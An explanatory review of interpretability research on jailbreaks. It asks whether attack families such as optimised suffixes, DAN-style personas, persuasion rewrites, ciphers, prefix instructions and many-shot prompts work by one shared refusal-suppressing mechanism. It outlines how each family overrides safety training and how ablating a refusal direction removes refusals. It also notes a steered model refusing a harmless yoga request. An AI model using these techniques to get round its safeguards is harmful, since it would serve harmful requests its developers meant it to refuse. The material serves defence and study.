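# Evidence that jailbreak families leave distinct internal signatures

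## How refusal is measured inside a model, and which attacks are compared

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained language model answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for things like malware or help with fraud, and users have been finding ways around that training since ChatGPT was first released. For example, they put the request in a story, encode it in a cipher, or append a string of apparent nonsense. Jailbreaks built in the same way form an attack family.

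In every successful attack, the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse, but researchers disagree about what happens inside the model. Some think every attack works through a single mechanism, meaning that the same chain of internal causes turns the refusal into an answer. Others think different families of attack leave different internal signatures, which are patterns in the model's internal numbers that an observer could use to tell the families apart, and that the families may also work by different mechanisms. The disagreement matters in practice because a defence aimed at a shared mechanism should stop every family, while a defence aimed at one of several mechanisms will not stop attacks that use the others.

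### Tokens, layers and the chat template

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 18 in a small model such as Gemma 2B to 80 in Llama-3 70B. Each layer adds something to each token's vector. Its attention component brings in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens, and a small network, the MLP, then processes each token on its own. For the token at position $i$ and layer $l$:

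$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The running total $x_i$ is the token's residual stream, and its value at one layer is an activation. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so an activation can't reflect any later text. The model uses the last token's final activation to compute probabilities for the next token.

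Software wraps each request to a chat model in a chat template, fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Two positions in the resulting text matter for nearly everything that follows: the last token of the request and the last token of the template after it. The first is the earliest point at which an activation can reflect the whole request. The second has no content of its own, but the model starts its answer from it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations group by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second. According to a post about the paper, they first looked at these positions because models refuse far less when the template tokens are missing.

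### Directions and projections

Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in activation space and find it by subtraction. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, take the mean activation of each set at the same token position and layer, and subtract. With $\mu$ as the harmful mean and $\nu$ as the harmless mean:

$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}, \qquad \text{projection of } x = \hat{r} \cdot x$$

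The vector $\hat{r}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the projection measures how far an activation $x$ extends along it.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (3, 6) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 5). Two harmless ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means, $r$, is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting onto $\hat{r}$ gives 6.6 and 6.2 for the harmful requests and 1.6 and 1.2 for the harmless ones.

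If a jailbreak prompt has activation (5, 0), its projection is 3.0, far below the harmful pair, which suggests that the attack lowered the signal. A jailbreak from another family, with activation (−3, 6), also projects to 3.0. The two points are 10 units apart, twice the distance between the harmful and harmless means, but the projection misses this difference because it is perpendicular to $\hat{r}$. Two attacks can therefore have the same projection and still differ in other directions. Some papers instead report cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. The two jailbreaks have cosine similarities of 0.60 and 0.45, so the choice of measure can also create or hide a difference.

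The same arithmetic allows interventions. To remove a direction, a researcher subtracts an activation's projection along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Removing the component along $r$ from the harmful activation (5, 4) leaves (1.28, −0.96), whose projection onto $r$ is 0. Adding $r$ to the harmless activation (2, 0) gives the harmful activation (5, 4).

### What probes, steering and patching can show

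A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt is harmful or which attack family it belongs to. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, adds that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property. This is a particular concern for jailbreaks, because a prompt in cipher and a prompt written as a story look so different that a probe could separate them by their surface form alone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening.

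The simplest intervention is steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's activations, or subtract one, as it runs and observe its behavior. If adding a direction produces refusals, the direction is sufficient to cause them. This doesn't show whether the model relies on the direction with ordinary prompts, or what the direction represents, since Zhao and colleagues could produce refusals by steering along either of two different directions.

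Activation patching can locate more precisely where in a model an effect arises. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, illustrates it with two prompts. A model completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation is enough by itself to influence which city the model names. In work on jailbreaks, the two prompts might be a refused request and its jailbroken version.

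If patching an activation leaves the model's answer unchanged, that activation may still contribute to the behaviour. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), several redundant circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may be spread over more than one activation. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds that patching one site at a time can miss interactions between sites, so a proposed mechanism can fit every single-site measurement and still wrongly predict what happens when two components change together.

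### The single refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, June 2024) is the reference point for later work. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless requests from the mean activation on 128 harmful ones, which gave one candidate vector for every template token at every layer. They then chose the vector whose removal best suppressed refusal on a small validation set, considering only vectors that induced refusal when added and barely changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests when removed.

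After that one direction was removed at all layers and all tokens, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests tended to answer them. Adding the same direction at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction left other abilities mostly intact. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on the general-knowledge test MMLU without the direction and 79.9% with it, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell slightly.

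Removing the direction was much less effective in Llama-2 7B under the model's default system prompt, which explicitly tells it to avoid harmful content. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, removal raised the share of harmful answers from 7% to 79% in Qwen 7B. In Llama-2 7B, the share rose from zero to only 23% with the default prompt, but was 80% without it. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the model was following the prompt's instructions, an ability their edit had left intact. If so, a model can decline a request by a route that does not depend on the direction they removed. Later researchers have argued that refusal itself occupies several directions.

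Two features of the method matter for any comparison between attacks. First, the best place to extract the refusal direction varies by model. In nine of the 13 models the best vector came from the last template token and in the other four from an earlier one, at depths ranging from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through the layers. Second, because the harmful requests were also largely the ones the models refused, the subtraction cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof more than a careful study of how to extract such a direction, and warned that it might not carry over to larger or proprietary models.

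### The attack families

Optimised suffixes are the family furthest from ordinary language, and they usually mean nothing to a human reader. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG leaves the user's request intact and appends tokens that make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. An automatic search chooses these tokens using the model's own gradients. The suffix complicates measurement because the user's turn ends with the attack's tokens rather than the request's.

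Persona attacks ask the model to play a character without its usual restrictions. DAN ("Do Anything Now") and AIM recur as examples in the literature. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts, with a mean length of 555 tokens, from online communities and other sources. Many combined role play with other techniques, such as claiming that the user has special privileges.

A third group of attacks rewrites the request in fluent, plausible prose. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) draws on social-science research to produce persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP). *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) automates the process with PAIR, in which one language model proposes a prompt and revises it based on the target's response. PAIR's attacker uses logical appeal, appeal to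 authority or role play, so its output overlaps with both PAP and the persona prompts.

Obfuscation changes the form of the request, for example with ciphers, encodings or unusual spellings, so that it no longer resembles the harmful requests used in safety training. *CodeAttack* (2024) recasts the request as code for the model to complete. Format and prefix instructions leave the request readable but constrain the reply. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied prompts that dictate how the answer must begin or rule out the usual wording of a refusal.

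Many-shot prompts place a long series of invented dialogues, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, before the real request. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) tested up to 256 dialogues and found that the attack becomes more effective as their number grows, following a power law. Performance on harmless tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt follows the same kind of curve, which suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning.

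These families are conventions, and their boundaries vary between papers. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts into three types. They found some form of pretence in 97% of the prompts, and many prompts belonged to more than one type. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, use seven families that they describe as mechanism-oriented, but by mechanism they mean the prompt's linguistic strategy, not anything they measured inside a model.

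Success rates also need care, because a person or a program has to judge whether each answer is harmful. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with a panel of three human annotators and found agreement of 66% to 88%. They chose a judge that rarely raised false alarms for that reason, but it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks.

### Two explanations for failure

In July 2023, Wei and colleagues claimed that jailbreaks work in different ways, tracing them to two separate failures of safety training. This claim goes further than sorting prompts by form, since prompts that differ in form may still work the same way.

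Wei and colleagues called one failure competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If a prompt tells the model to begin with a cheerful agreement, the model does so because the instruction looks harmless. A refusal would be very unlikely after such an opening in the text the model learned from, so the model carries on. They also place the DAN jailbreak in this category. The other failure, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns to read Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, but has probably never seen an example of refusing a request written in it.

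To test the first idea, they changed the parts of each attack that should matter if the idea is right. On 32 harmful requests, instructing GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable opening got an answer 22% of the time, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. Rules against refusal wording worked on 25% of the requests, and the opposite rules worked on none.

The differences between models are stronger evidence for two kinds of failure. The AIM persona succeeded on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, while Base64 succeeded on 3%, 34% and 38%, respectively. GPT-3.5 mostly could not understand the encoded text. Claude refused even a harmless request inside a persona prompt, which fits other signs that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. That training evidently did not carry over to encoded requests.

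This is suggestive, but a single mechanism could produce the same pattern. Both attacks might suppress the same internal signal, and Claude might just be better at recognising personas before they can suppress it. Differences between models can also arise by chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and compared which prompts broke them. Models that shared a pretraining run but differed in the random seed of their safety training agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.984. Between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811, and the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in only 27% of pairs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues note that studies of refusal directions also examine a single trained copy of each model.

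Even so, the split has lasted. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still builds on it. It does not divide the families cleanly. Some of Wei and colleagues' own test prompts combined a prefix instruction with an encoding, and many-shot prompts, which came later, fit neither category very well. Because GPT-4 and Claude were proprietary, Wei and colleagues also could not look for the two failures directly. They had only the models' answers to work from, and they described their confirmation as indirect.

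## What would show that two attacks work differently

When researchers report that two jailbreaks work differently, they may mean that the attacks leave different signatures, act at different tokens or layers, or turn refusals into answers through different causes. Only a difference in cause would mean two mechanisms, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability papers often describe correlations in causal language.

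### Signature, location and cause

Differences in signature are easy to find, even between attacks that presumably work the same way. For example, a probe could distinguish a persona prompt from its French translation almost perfectly, because a model's activations reflect the language of the text.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) tested whether the activations that carry a readable signature are also the ones that cause a model's output. Huang and Chang trained a vision model to count shapes in an image, which the model processes as a grid of patches. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the patches containing shapes with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, yet replacing a single shape's activation could change the answer from one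 to two. The study used one model on an artificial task, so it shows that such mismatches happen but not how common they are in chat models.

Two attacks can also act at different tokens simply because they occupy different places in the prompt. A suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change the activations at the request's tokens, whereas a persona placed before the request can. This difference would appear even if both attacks suppressed refusal in the same way. Finding where an effect arises also doesn't reveal how to control it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where a tracing method located facts in language models with how well researchers could edit those facts at each layer. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

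Interventions can support causal claims, but only narrow ones. Joshi and colleagues point out that if changing some activations changes how often a model refuses, those activations influence refusal under the conditions tested. That doesn't make them *the* refusal mechanism or guarantee that the same change would stop a new jailbreak.

### Why a low refusal signal does not identify the cause

In a simple picture of refusal, the model processes the request, detects that it is harmful, selects refusal and writes its answer accordingly. Real models may not separate these stages of computation so neatly. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction at the template tokens, where it indicates whether the model has selected refusal.

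A cipher might prevent the model from recognising that a request is harmful, while a persona might let the model recognise the harm but stop that from leading to a refusal. The refusal signal would be low in both cases, because the decision to refuse depends on the steps before it. A low signal therefore shows that something went wrong at the decision or earlier, but doesn't show what went wrong.

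In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Llama-3.1 8B. Successful DAN and CodeAttack prompts both had low refusal signals, but the harmfulness signal stayed high under DAN and fell under CodeAttack. Under PAIR, which rewrites the request, the refusal signal was high, but the model still answered. These differences in signature suggest where each attack might interrupt the process that leads to refusal, but an intervention would be needed to confirm it.

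If one intervention stops several attack families, as some steering vectors do, the attacks may share a cause, or the intervention may act after the point where their effects merge. For example, adding the refusal direction late in the model's processing could restore refusal whichever earlier step an attack disrupted. Similarly, a smoke alarm can stay silent because someone has covered its sensor or cut the wire to its siren. Powering the siren directly makes a noise in both cases, so it doesn't identify the fault.

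Intervening earlier, on the harmfulness signal, is more informative. If CodeAttack works by hiding the harm, then raising this signal to its level for the plain request should restore the refusal. The same change should do little against DAN, which leaves the signal high. Researchers would need to avoid exceeding the normal level, because too strong a signal might force a refusal even where an attack has weakened the connection between recognizing harm and refusing.

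### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they use brain injuries to work out which mental abilities are separate. Their strongest evidence is a double dissociation, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) illustrates it with two patients. After brain surgery, HM could not form new long-term memories, but he could still repeat a string of digits normally. KF had the reverse problem after a head injury. He could recall only the first of two digits, but he learned new material normally. The leading theory at the time, that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory, could explain HM but not KF.

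For jailbreaks, interventions take the place of injuries, and attacks take the place of tasks. Suppose attacks A and B each succeed on 80% of requests without intervention, and two interventions change the success rates as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Invented success rates | Intervention 1 | Intervention 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack A | 10% | 75% |
| Attack B | 75% | 10% |

The results for Intervention 1 alone would not show that the attacks work differently, because B might just be a stronger version of A. Suppose a plain harmful request produces a refusal signal of 10, and the model refuses whenever the signal is above 5. Attack A lowers the signal by 6, to 4, and attack B lowers it by 9, to 1. An intervention that adds 2 stops A, whose signal rises to 6, but not B, whose signal rises only to 3. Adding 5 stops both. No amount stops B but not A, so a single signal cannot also produce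 the results for Intervention 2.

Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, give a general proof, which they apply to theories of visual awareness. Here, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the amounts by which the two interventions raise a single refusal signal, and let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the attacks' success rates, neither of which ever increases as the signal rises. The invented results then require:

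$$f_A(s_1) < f_A(s_2) \Rightarrow s_1 > s_2, \qquad f_B(s_1) > f_B(s_2) \Rightarrow s_1 < s_2$$

Both conclusions cannot be true, so the interventions must differ in more than how far they raise one shared signal.

In a double dissociation, each attack responds better to a different intervention, so the comparison has to run across the rows of the table. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, warns that a reversed ranking within the columns is not enough. For example, Intervention 1 might leave A with a 40% success rate and B with 60%, while Intervention 2 leaves A with 20% and B with 10%. The more successful attack changes from B to A, but Intervention 2 works better against both, so it could be a stronger version of Intervention 1.

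Jailbreak researchers have one advantage over neuropsychologists, which is that they can apply both interventions to identical copies of one model. The patients HM and KF had different brains as well as different injuries.

Even a true double dissociation doesn't prove that two attacks have entirely separate mechanisms. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut built in 1995 to link written words to their meanings. Damaging one set of connections mainly impaired its handling of abstract words, and damaging another set mainly impaired concrete words. Yet both kinds of word used all the connections, to different degrees, rather than separate modules. Two jailbreaks could overlap in the same way. Davies concludes that double dissociation supports separate components as the best available explanation but doesn't prove them.

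An apparent difference between two attacks can also arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributed them to ordinary random variation. The risk is greater in jailbreak studies because researchers can try many layers, directions and intervention strengths, then report the combination that gives the clearest contrast. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, guarded against this in their main interventions by choosing the settings on about a quarter of their requests and keeping them fixed for the rest.

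### What a fair comparison needs

Each attack family should use the same harmful requests. Otherwise, an apparent difference between personas and ciphers might come from the topics of the requests, such as fraud in one and weapons in the other. Chowdhury and colleagues went further and wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They placed both in the same role-play prompt, so subtracting one from the other removed much of the effect of the role play's wording.

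Successful and failed attempts also need separate analysis, because averaging them together can hide how they differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) maps the features that influence a model's output and the connections between them. In one example, a failed attack reduced the number of connections by 76%, while a successful attack in another example made the map more complex.

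Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests remained inside a role-play prompt. Among successful attacks on three models, 75–80% remained at the request, but only 9–14% at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. In failed attacks, only 26–30% remained at the opening tokens even though the model refused, so most of the drop came with the role play whether or not it worked. Without the failed attacks, the whole drop might look like the cause of success. Comparing families only on requests where both succeed would also prevent one family's easier successes from distorting the result.

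Prompt length is harder to control. Persona prompts are often hundreds of tokens long, while a suffix adds far fewer, and length alone may shift the activations. Researchers can compare each attack with harmless text of the same length and layout. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, instead repeat or skip some of the plain request's activations until the sequence is as long as the jailbreak's. This allows patching between prompts of unequal length, but it doesn't remove the effects of length itself.

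Researchers can overlook other differences between prompts. In Chowdhury and colleagues' main comparison, the plain requests to Llama and Qwen included a one-line system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition. That makes the system message a less likely explanation for the Llama and Qwen results, but doesn't rule it out.

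Both attacks should also run on the same model. When Chowdhury and colleagues steered against the effect of a fictional scenario, harmful answers fell by 72 percentage points in Gemma-2 9B but by only 13 in Qwen3 14B. If one researcher tested a persona on Gemma and another tested a cipher on Qwen, they could easily mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the attacks.

Attacks that rewrite the request can also make it less harmful. If the new wording asks for general background instead of instructions, the model may answer because there is little left to refuse, and its harmfulness signal would correctly fall. This could explain PAIR's low harmfulness signal in Chua and colleagues' study. However, once the model began answering, its activations resembled those for other harmful answers, which counts against that explanation. Researchers could check directly by asking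 judges to rate how harmful the rewritten request is and decide whether the answer fulfils the original one. They can also avoid the problem by using attacks that don't need a language model to rewrite the request, such as the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which all use fixed templates, some with an encoding.

Finally, interventions need testing on harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything will resist every attack. The steering that worked so well in Gemma also raised refusals of harmless requests by 87 points, so we can learn little from its success about how the attack works.

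### How many mechanisms there are depends on the level of detail

Whether two jailbreaks work differently depends on how detailed the description is, because all jailbreaks make the model answer instead of refusing, but each prompt might do so in its own way. Kumar and Ahuja look for the smallest set of changes that makes a model refuse a particular successful jailbreak, as judged by the first token of its reply. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into often interpretable features. For one jailbreak, which told Llama-3.1 8B it was in a "Developer Mode", the explanation depended on the layer they examined. At layer 11, two changes were enough, strengthening a feature associated with harmful requests and weakening one associated with harmless requests for code. At layer 3, the same jailbreak took five changes, and Kumar and Ahuja could not interpret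 the last one.

A single attack can also have parts that act through different components. Chowdhury and colleagues separated the fictional scenario in their role-play prompts from the instructions that followed the request. In Llama-3.1 8B, they reduced the scenario's effect most by replacing the outputs of three attention heads (parallel units within the attention component) at layer 15, and the instructions' effect most by replacing the MLP output at layer 10. Someone could reasonably count these as two mechanisms or as one mechanism with two inputs. Chowdhury and colleagues claim neither, because their further tests did not identify the pathway from these components to the answer.

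How many types of attack to count therefore depends on the purpose of the count. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) sort attacks into three types, whereas Wei and colleagues had two kinds of failure. They ask whether the types act differently inside the model and whether robustness to one type carries over to the others. The second question suggests treating two attacks as having different mechanisms, for practical purposes, if researchers can block either one while the other still works. Some findings are stronger evidence of this than others.

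| Finding | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations distinguish two families on the same requests, or a probe trained on one family misses the other | Different signatures | Whether the difference affects the answer |
| Patching restores refusal at different tokens or layers | Different locations | Whether the attacks make the same change in both places |
| One intervention stops A but not B | Possibly different causes | Whether B is just stronger |
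| One intervention stops A but not B, and another stops B but not A | At least partly different causes | How much of the mechanism the attacks share |
| A late intervention, such as adding the refusal direction, stops both | A shared route to refusal | Whether the attacks differ before that point |
| Restoring an earlier signal to its normal level stops both | A shared cause at that stage | Whether the attacks also differ elsewhere |

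A causal finding is more convincing if it holds on requests that were not used to choose the intervention, if the model still answers harmless requests after the intervention, and if the finding recurs in models from separate pretraining runs.

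## The evidence for one shared mechanism

According to the unified view, jailbreaks that look very different all work by lowering one signal that a model needs to refuse. This view grew out of work on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed that a model stops refusing when they remove this direction, then asked whether an attack could suppress it through the prompt alone.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused, running each one three times: unchanged, with an optimised suffix that jailbreaks the model, and with a random suffix of the same length. For the unchanged requests, the cosine similarity between the last token's activations and the refusal direction was high. It stayed high with the random suffixes but fell to roughly the level of harmless requests with the optimised suffix, so extra text alone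 can't explain the drop.

Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads that add most to the refusal direction. Under the optimised suffix, these heads added much less to it, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) studies this shift in attention in more detail. Other researchers report a similar loss of attention to the request in several attack families, and call it attention slipping.

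The experiment covered one model and one suffix, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. Its result also conflicts with earlier work by Andy Zou and others, who found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes may still strongly activate the components that produce refusal. But GCG succeeded less often in that study than attacks that suppressed those components more, so some of the strong activation may come from failed attempts.

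### Restoring the signal

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim, that adversarial attacks share "a universal mechanism". On Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, they tested four attacks: GCG, PAIR, a set of handwritten templates, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts automatically. For each attack, they averaged the change in activation from the plain requests to their successful jailbroken versions. In all three models, the average change pointed away from the refusal direction far more than chance would predict.

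They then intervened. While the model processed a successful jailbreak, they replaced its projection onto the refusal direction with $\bar{p}$, the average projection for the plain harmful requests:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} + \bar{p}\,\hat{r}$$

This undoes the attack's effect along $\hat{r}$ and leaves every other change in place. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks, with no visible loss in the quality of the model's writing. On Llama-3 8B, however, AutoDAN succeeded on only 2% of requests and the handwritten templates on 7%, compared with 10% for plain requests, so the evidence about those two attacks comes mostly from the other models.

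If attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction, a model that can refuse without it should resist them. Yu and colleagues trained models to refuse while the direction was removed, and compared them with models given ordinary refusal training on the same data. On Mistral 7B, ordinary training reduced GCG's success rate from 64% to 58%, while theirs reduced it to 17%. For the handwritten templates, ordinary training alone reduced the rate from 73% to 15%, and theirs reduced it to 7%. The comparison therefore supports the shared explanation much better for GCG than for the templates. Some GCG prompts still beat the new training, often by making the model switch to Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that their refusal direction did not cover such language because they computed it from ordinary English instructions.

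Coalson and Hong (2026) later tested a wider range of attacks in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They measured the refusal direction under six attacks on four models and found that its activation fell in most cases, by as much as 83%. They also trained models to have several independent refusal directions, which cut the average success of the six attacks to 1.6%. The unified view predicts this, but a defence can also stop many attacks by making a model more cautious. In the same study, ordinary refusal training cut average attack success on Llama-2 7B from 14.2% to 2.2%, while the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered fell from 72% to 30%.

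Studies using other methods have found the same tendency. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found that every attack it tested weakened the individual components that promote refusal and strengthened those that promote agreement, though to different degrees. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024), successful attacks moved harmful prompts further towards harmless ones than failed attacks did, but the movement was not uniform in Gemma 7B. The tendency may extend to models that take images. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) built a defence from a jailbreak direction in LLaVA-1.5 7B, and attack success changed by at most 1.7 percentage points when the direction came from a different attack dataset.

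### Vectors that work across attack types

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) made the broadest comparison of attack types in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, first posted in 2024. They applied 26 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests. The types included personas, optimised suffixes, style rules and requests for a Wikipedia article. Four of their seven models were easy to jailbreak (Vicuna 13B and 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), and the other three were better-defended Llama models.

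Instead of starting from a refusal direction, Ball and colleagues built a jailbreak vector for each type $j$. They subtracted the activation for each plain request $q$ from the activation for its jailbroken version $j(q)$, then averaged over a set $D$ of 282 requests:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\big[x(j(q)) - x(q)\big]$$

Ball and colleagues built a vector for each jailbreak type from the activations at the end of the user's turn, in a middle layer. A vector is meaningful only if the jailbreak works, so they kept 12 to 14 types for each of the four susceptible models. In each model, every pair of vectors had a positive cosine similarity, with means from 0.49 to 0.66. Activations in language models tend to crowd into a narrow cone, which could make any two vectors look alike. To check for this, they built one vector from Italian translations of the requests, which rarely jailbroke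 the models, and another from happy and sad statements. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those were to one another, although the gap was smaller in MPT.

To test whether the similarity affects behaviour, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted each type's vector in turn, at every token, while the model ran. All the vectors, including a random one for comparison, had the same length. The table gives the share of these jailbreaks that still worked, averaged over all combinations of vector and attack. The last column is for vectors from which they had removed the harmfulness direction.

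| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without harmfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |

A vector made from one type of jailbreak thus stopped nearly all the others. Even the GCG vector, which came from meaningless strings that differed for every request, stopped every persona and style-rule attack in the three models where Ball and colleagues could build it. Adding the vectors also made Vicuna 13B answer plain harmful requests. It answered 34% to 83% of them, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random vector. In the Llama models, Ball and colleagues could test only two or three types, on 37 to 50 successful jailbreaks, but the vectors again did far better than random ones.

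The random vector is a rough control because it sometimes stopped an attack by breaking the output. In Vicuna 13B, it cut one attack's success to zero by making the model produce nothing but a line break. The jailbreak vectors usually produced a proper refusal, but they had side effects. Qwen, the model where steering worked best, lost up to 16 percentage points on the MMLU knowledge test.

The averages also hide a few exceptions, one of which looks like a double dissociation. In MPT, the vector from an "evil confidant" persona stopped all 20 persona attacks but left 9 of 20 Wikipedia attacks working. The Wikipedia vector stopped all 20 Wikipedia attacks but left 3 of 20 persona attacks working. But this is the most striking of 91 possible pairs in that model, and a difference of three prompts could easily be due to chance.

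### How much the vectors have in common

A cosine similarity of 0.49 or 0.66 is hard to interpret by itself. One way to make it concrete is to ask how much of each vector lies along an axis common to all of them. Suppose there are $n$ vectors of length 1, and every pair has the same cosine similarity $c$. The shared axis then points along their mean, $m$. The squared length of $m$ is the sum of all $n^2$ inner products divided by $n^2$. Of those products, $n$ equal 1 and the other $n(n-1)$ equal $c$, so:

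$$\lVert m \rVert^2 = \frac{n + n(n-1)c}{n^2} = \frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}$$

This is also the share of each vector's squared length that lies along the axis. For 13 vectors, it is $(1+12c)/13$, which gives 53% when $c$ is 0.49 and 69% when $c$ is 0.66. The remaining 31% to 47% is specific to each type, and the remainders of any two types are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −1/12.

Real cosines vary, but if their average is $c$, the best single axis still holds at least this share of the total squared length. Some of the rest may belong to groups of related attacks instead of single types. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ball and colleagues plotted the activation changes for individual prompts, which formed clear clusters by jailbreak type, including one for GCG. In the Vicuna models, clusters for similar strategies, such as two sets of style rules, lay close together.

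So the study that best supports a shared mechanism also contains evidence of distinct signatures. The part of a vector specific to one attack type may have no effect on refusal, but it can affect how well a detector works. For example, Kirch and colleagues found that probes trained on some attack types often fail on others.

The common axis may also partly reflect the text or instructions that every effective attack type adds to a short, plain request, rather than jailbreaking itself. Neither control vector would reveal this, because translating a request or making a sad statement happy adds no instructions. A better control would put harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with role play.

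### Removing harmfulness from the vectors

Ball and colleagues proposed that the shared component reduces how harmful the request appears to the model. They built a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions with nearly the same wording. In every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from this direction. In most models, successful jailbreaks also had a weaker harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt than plain requests did.

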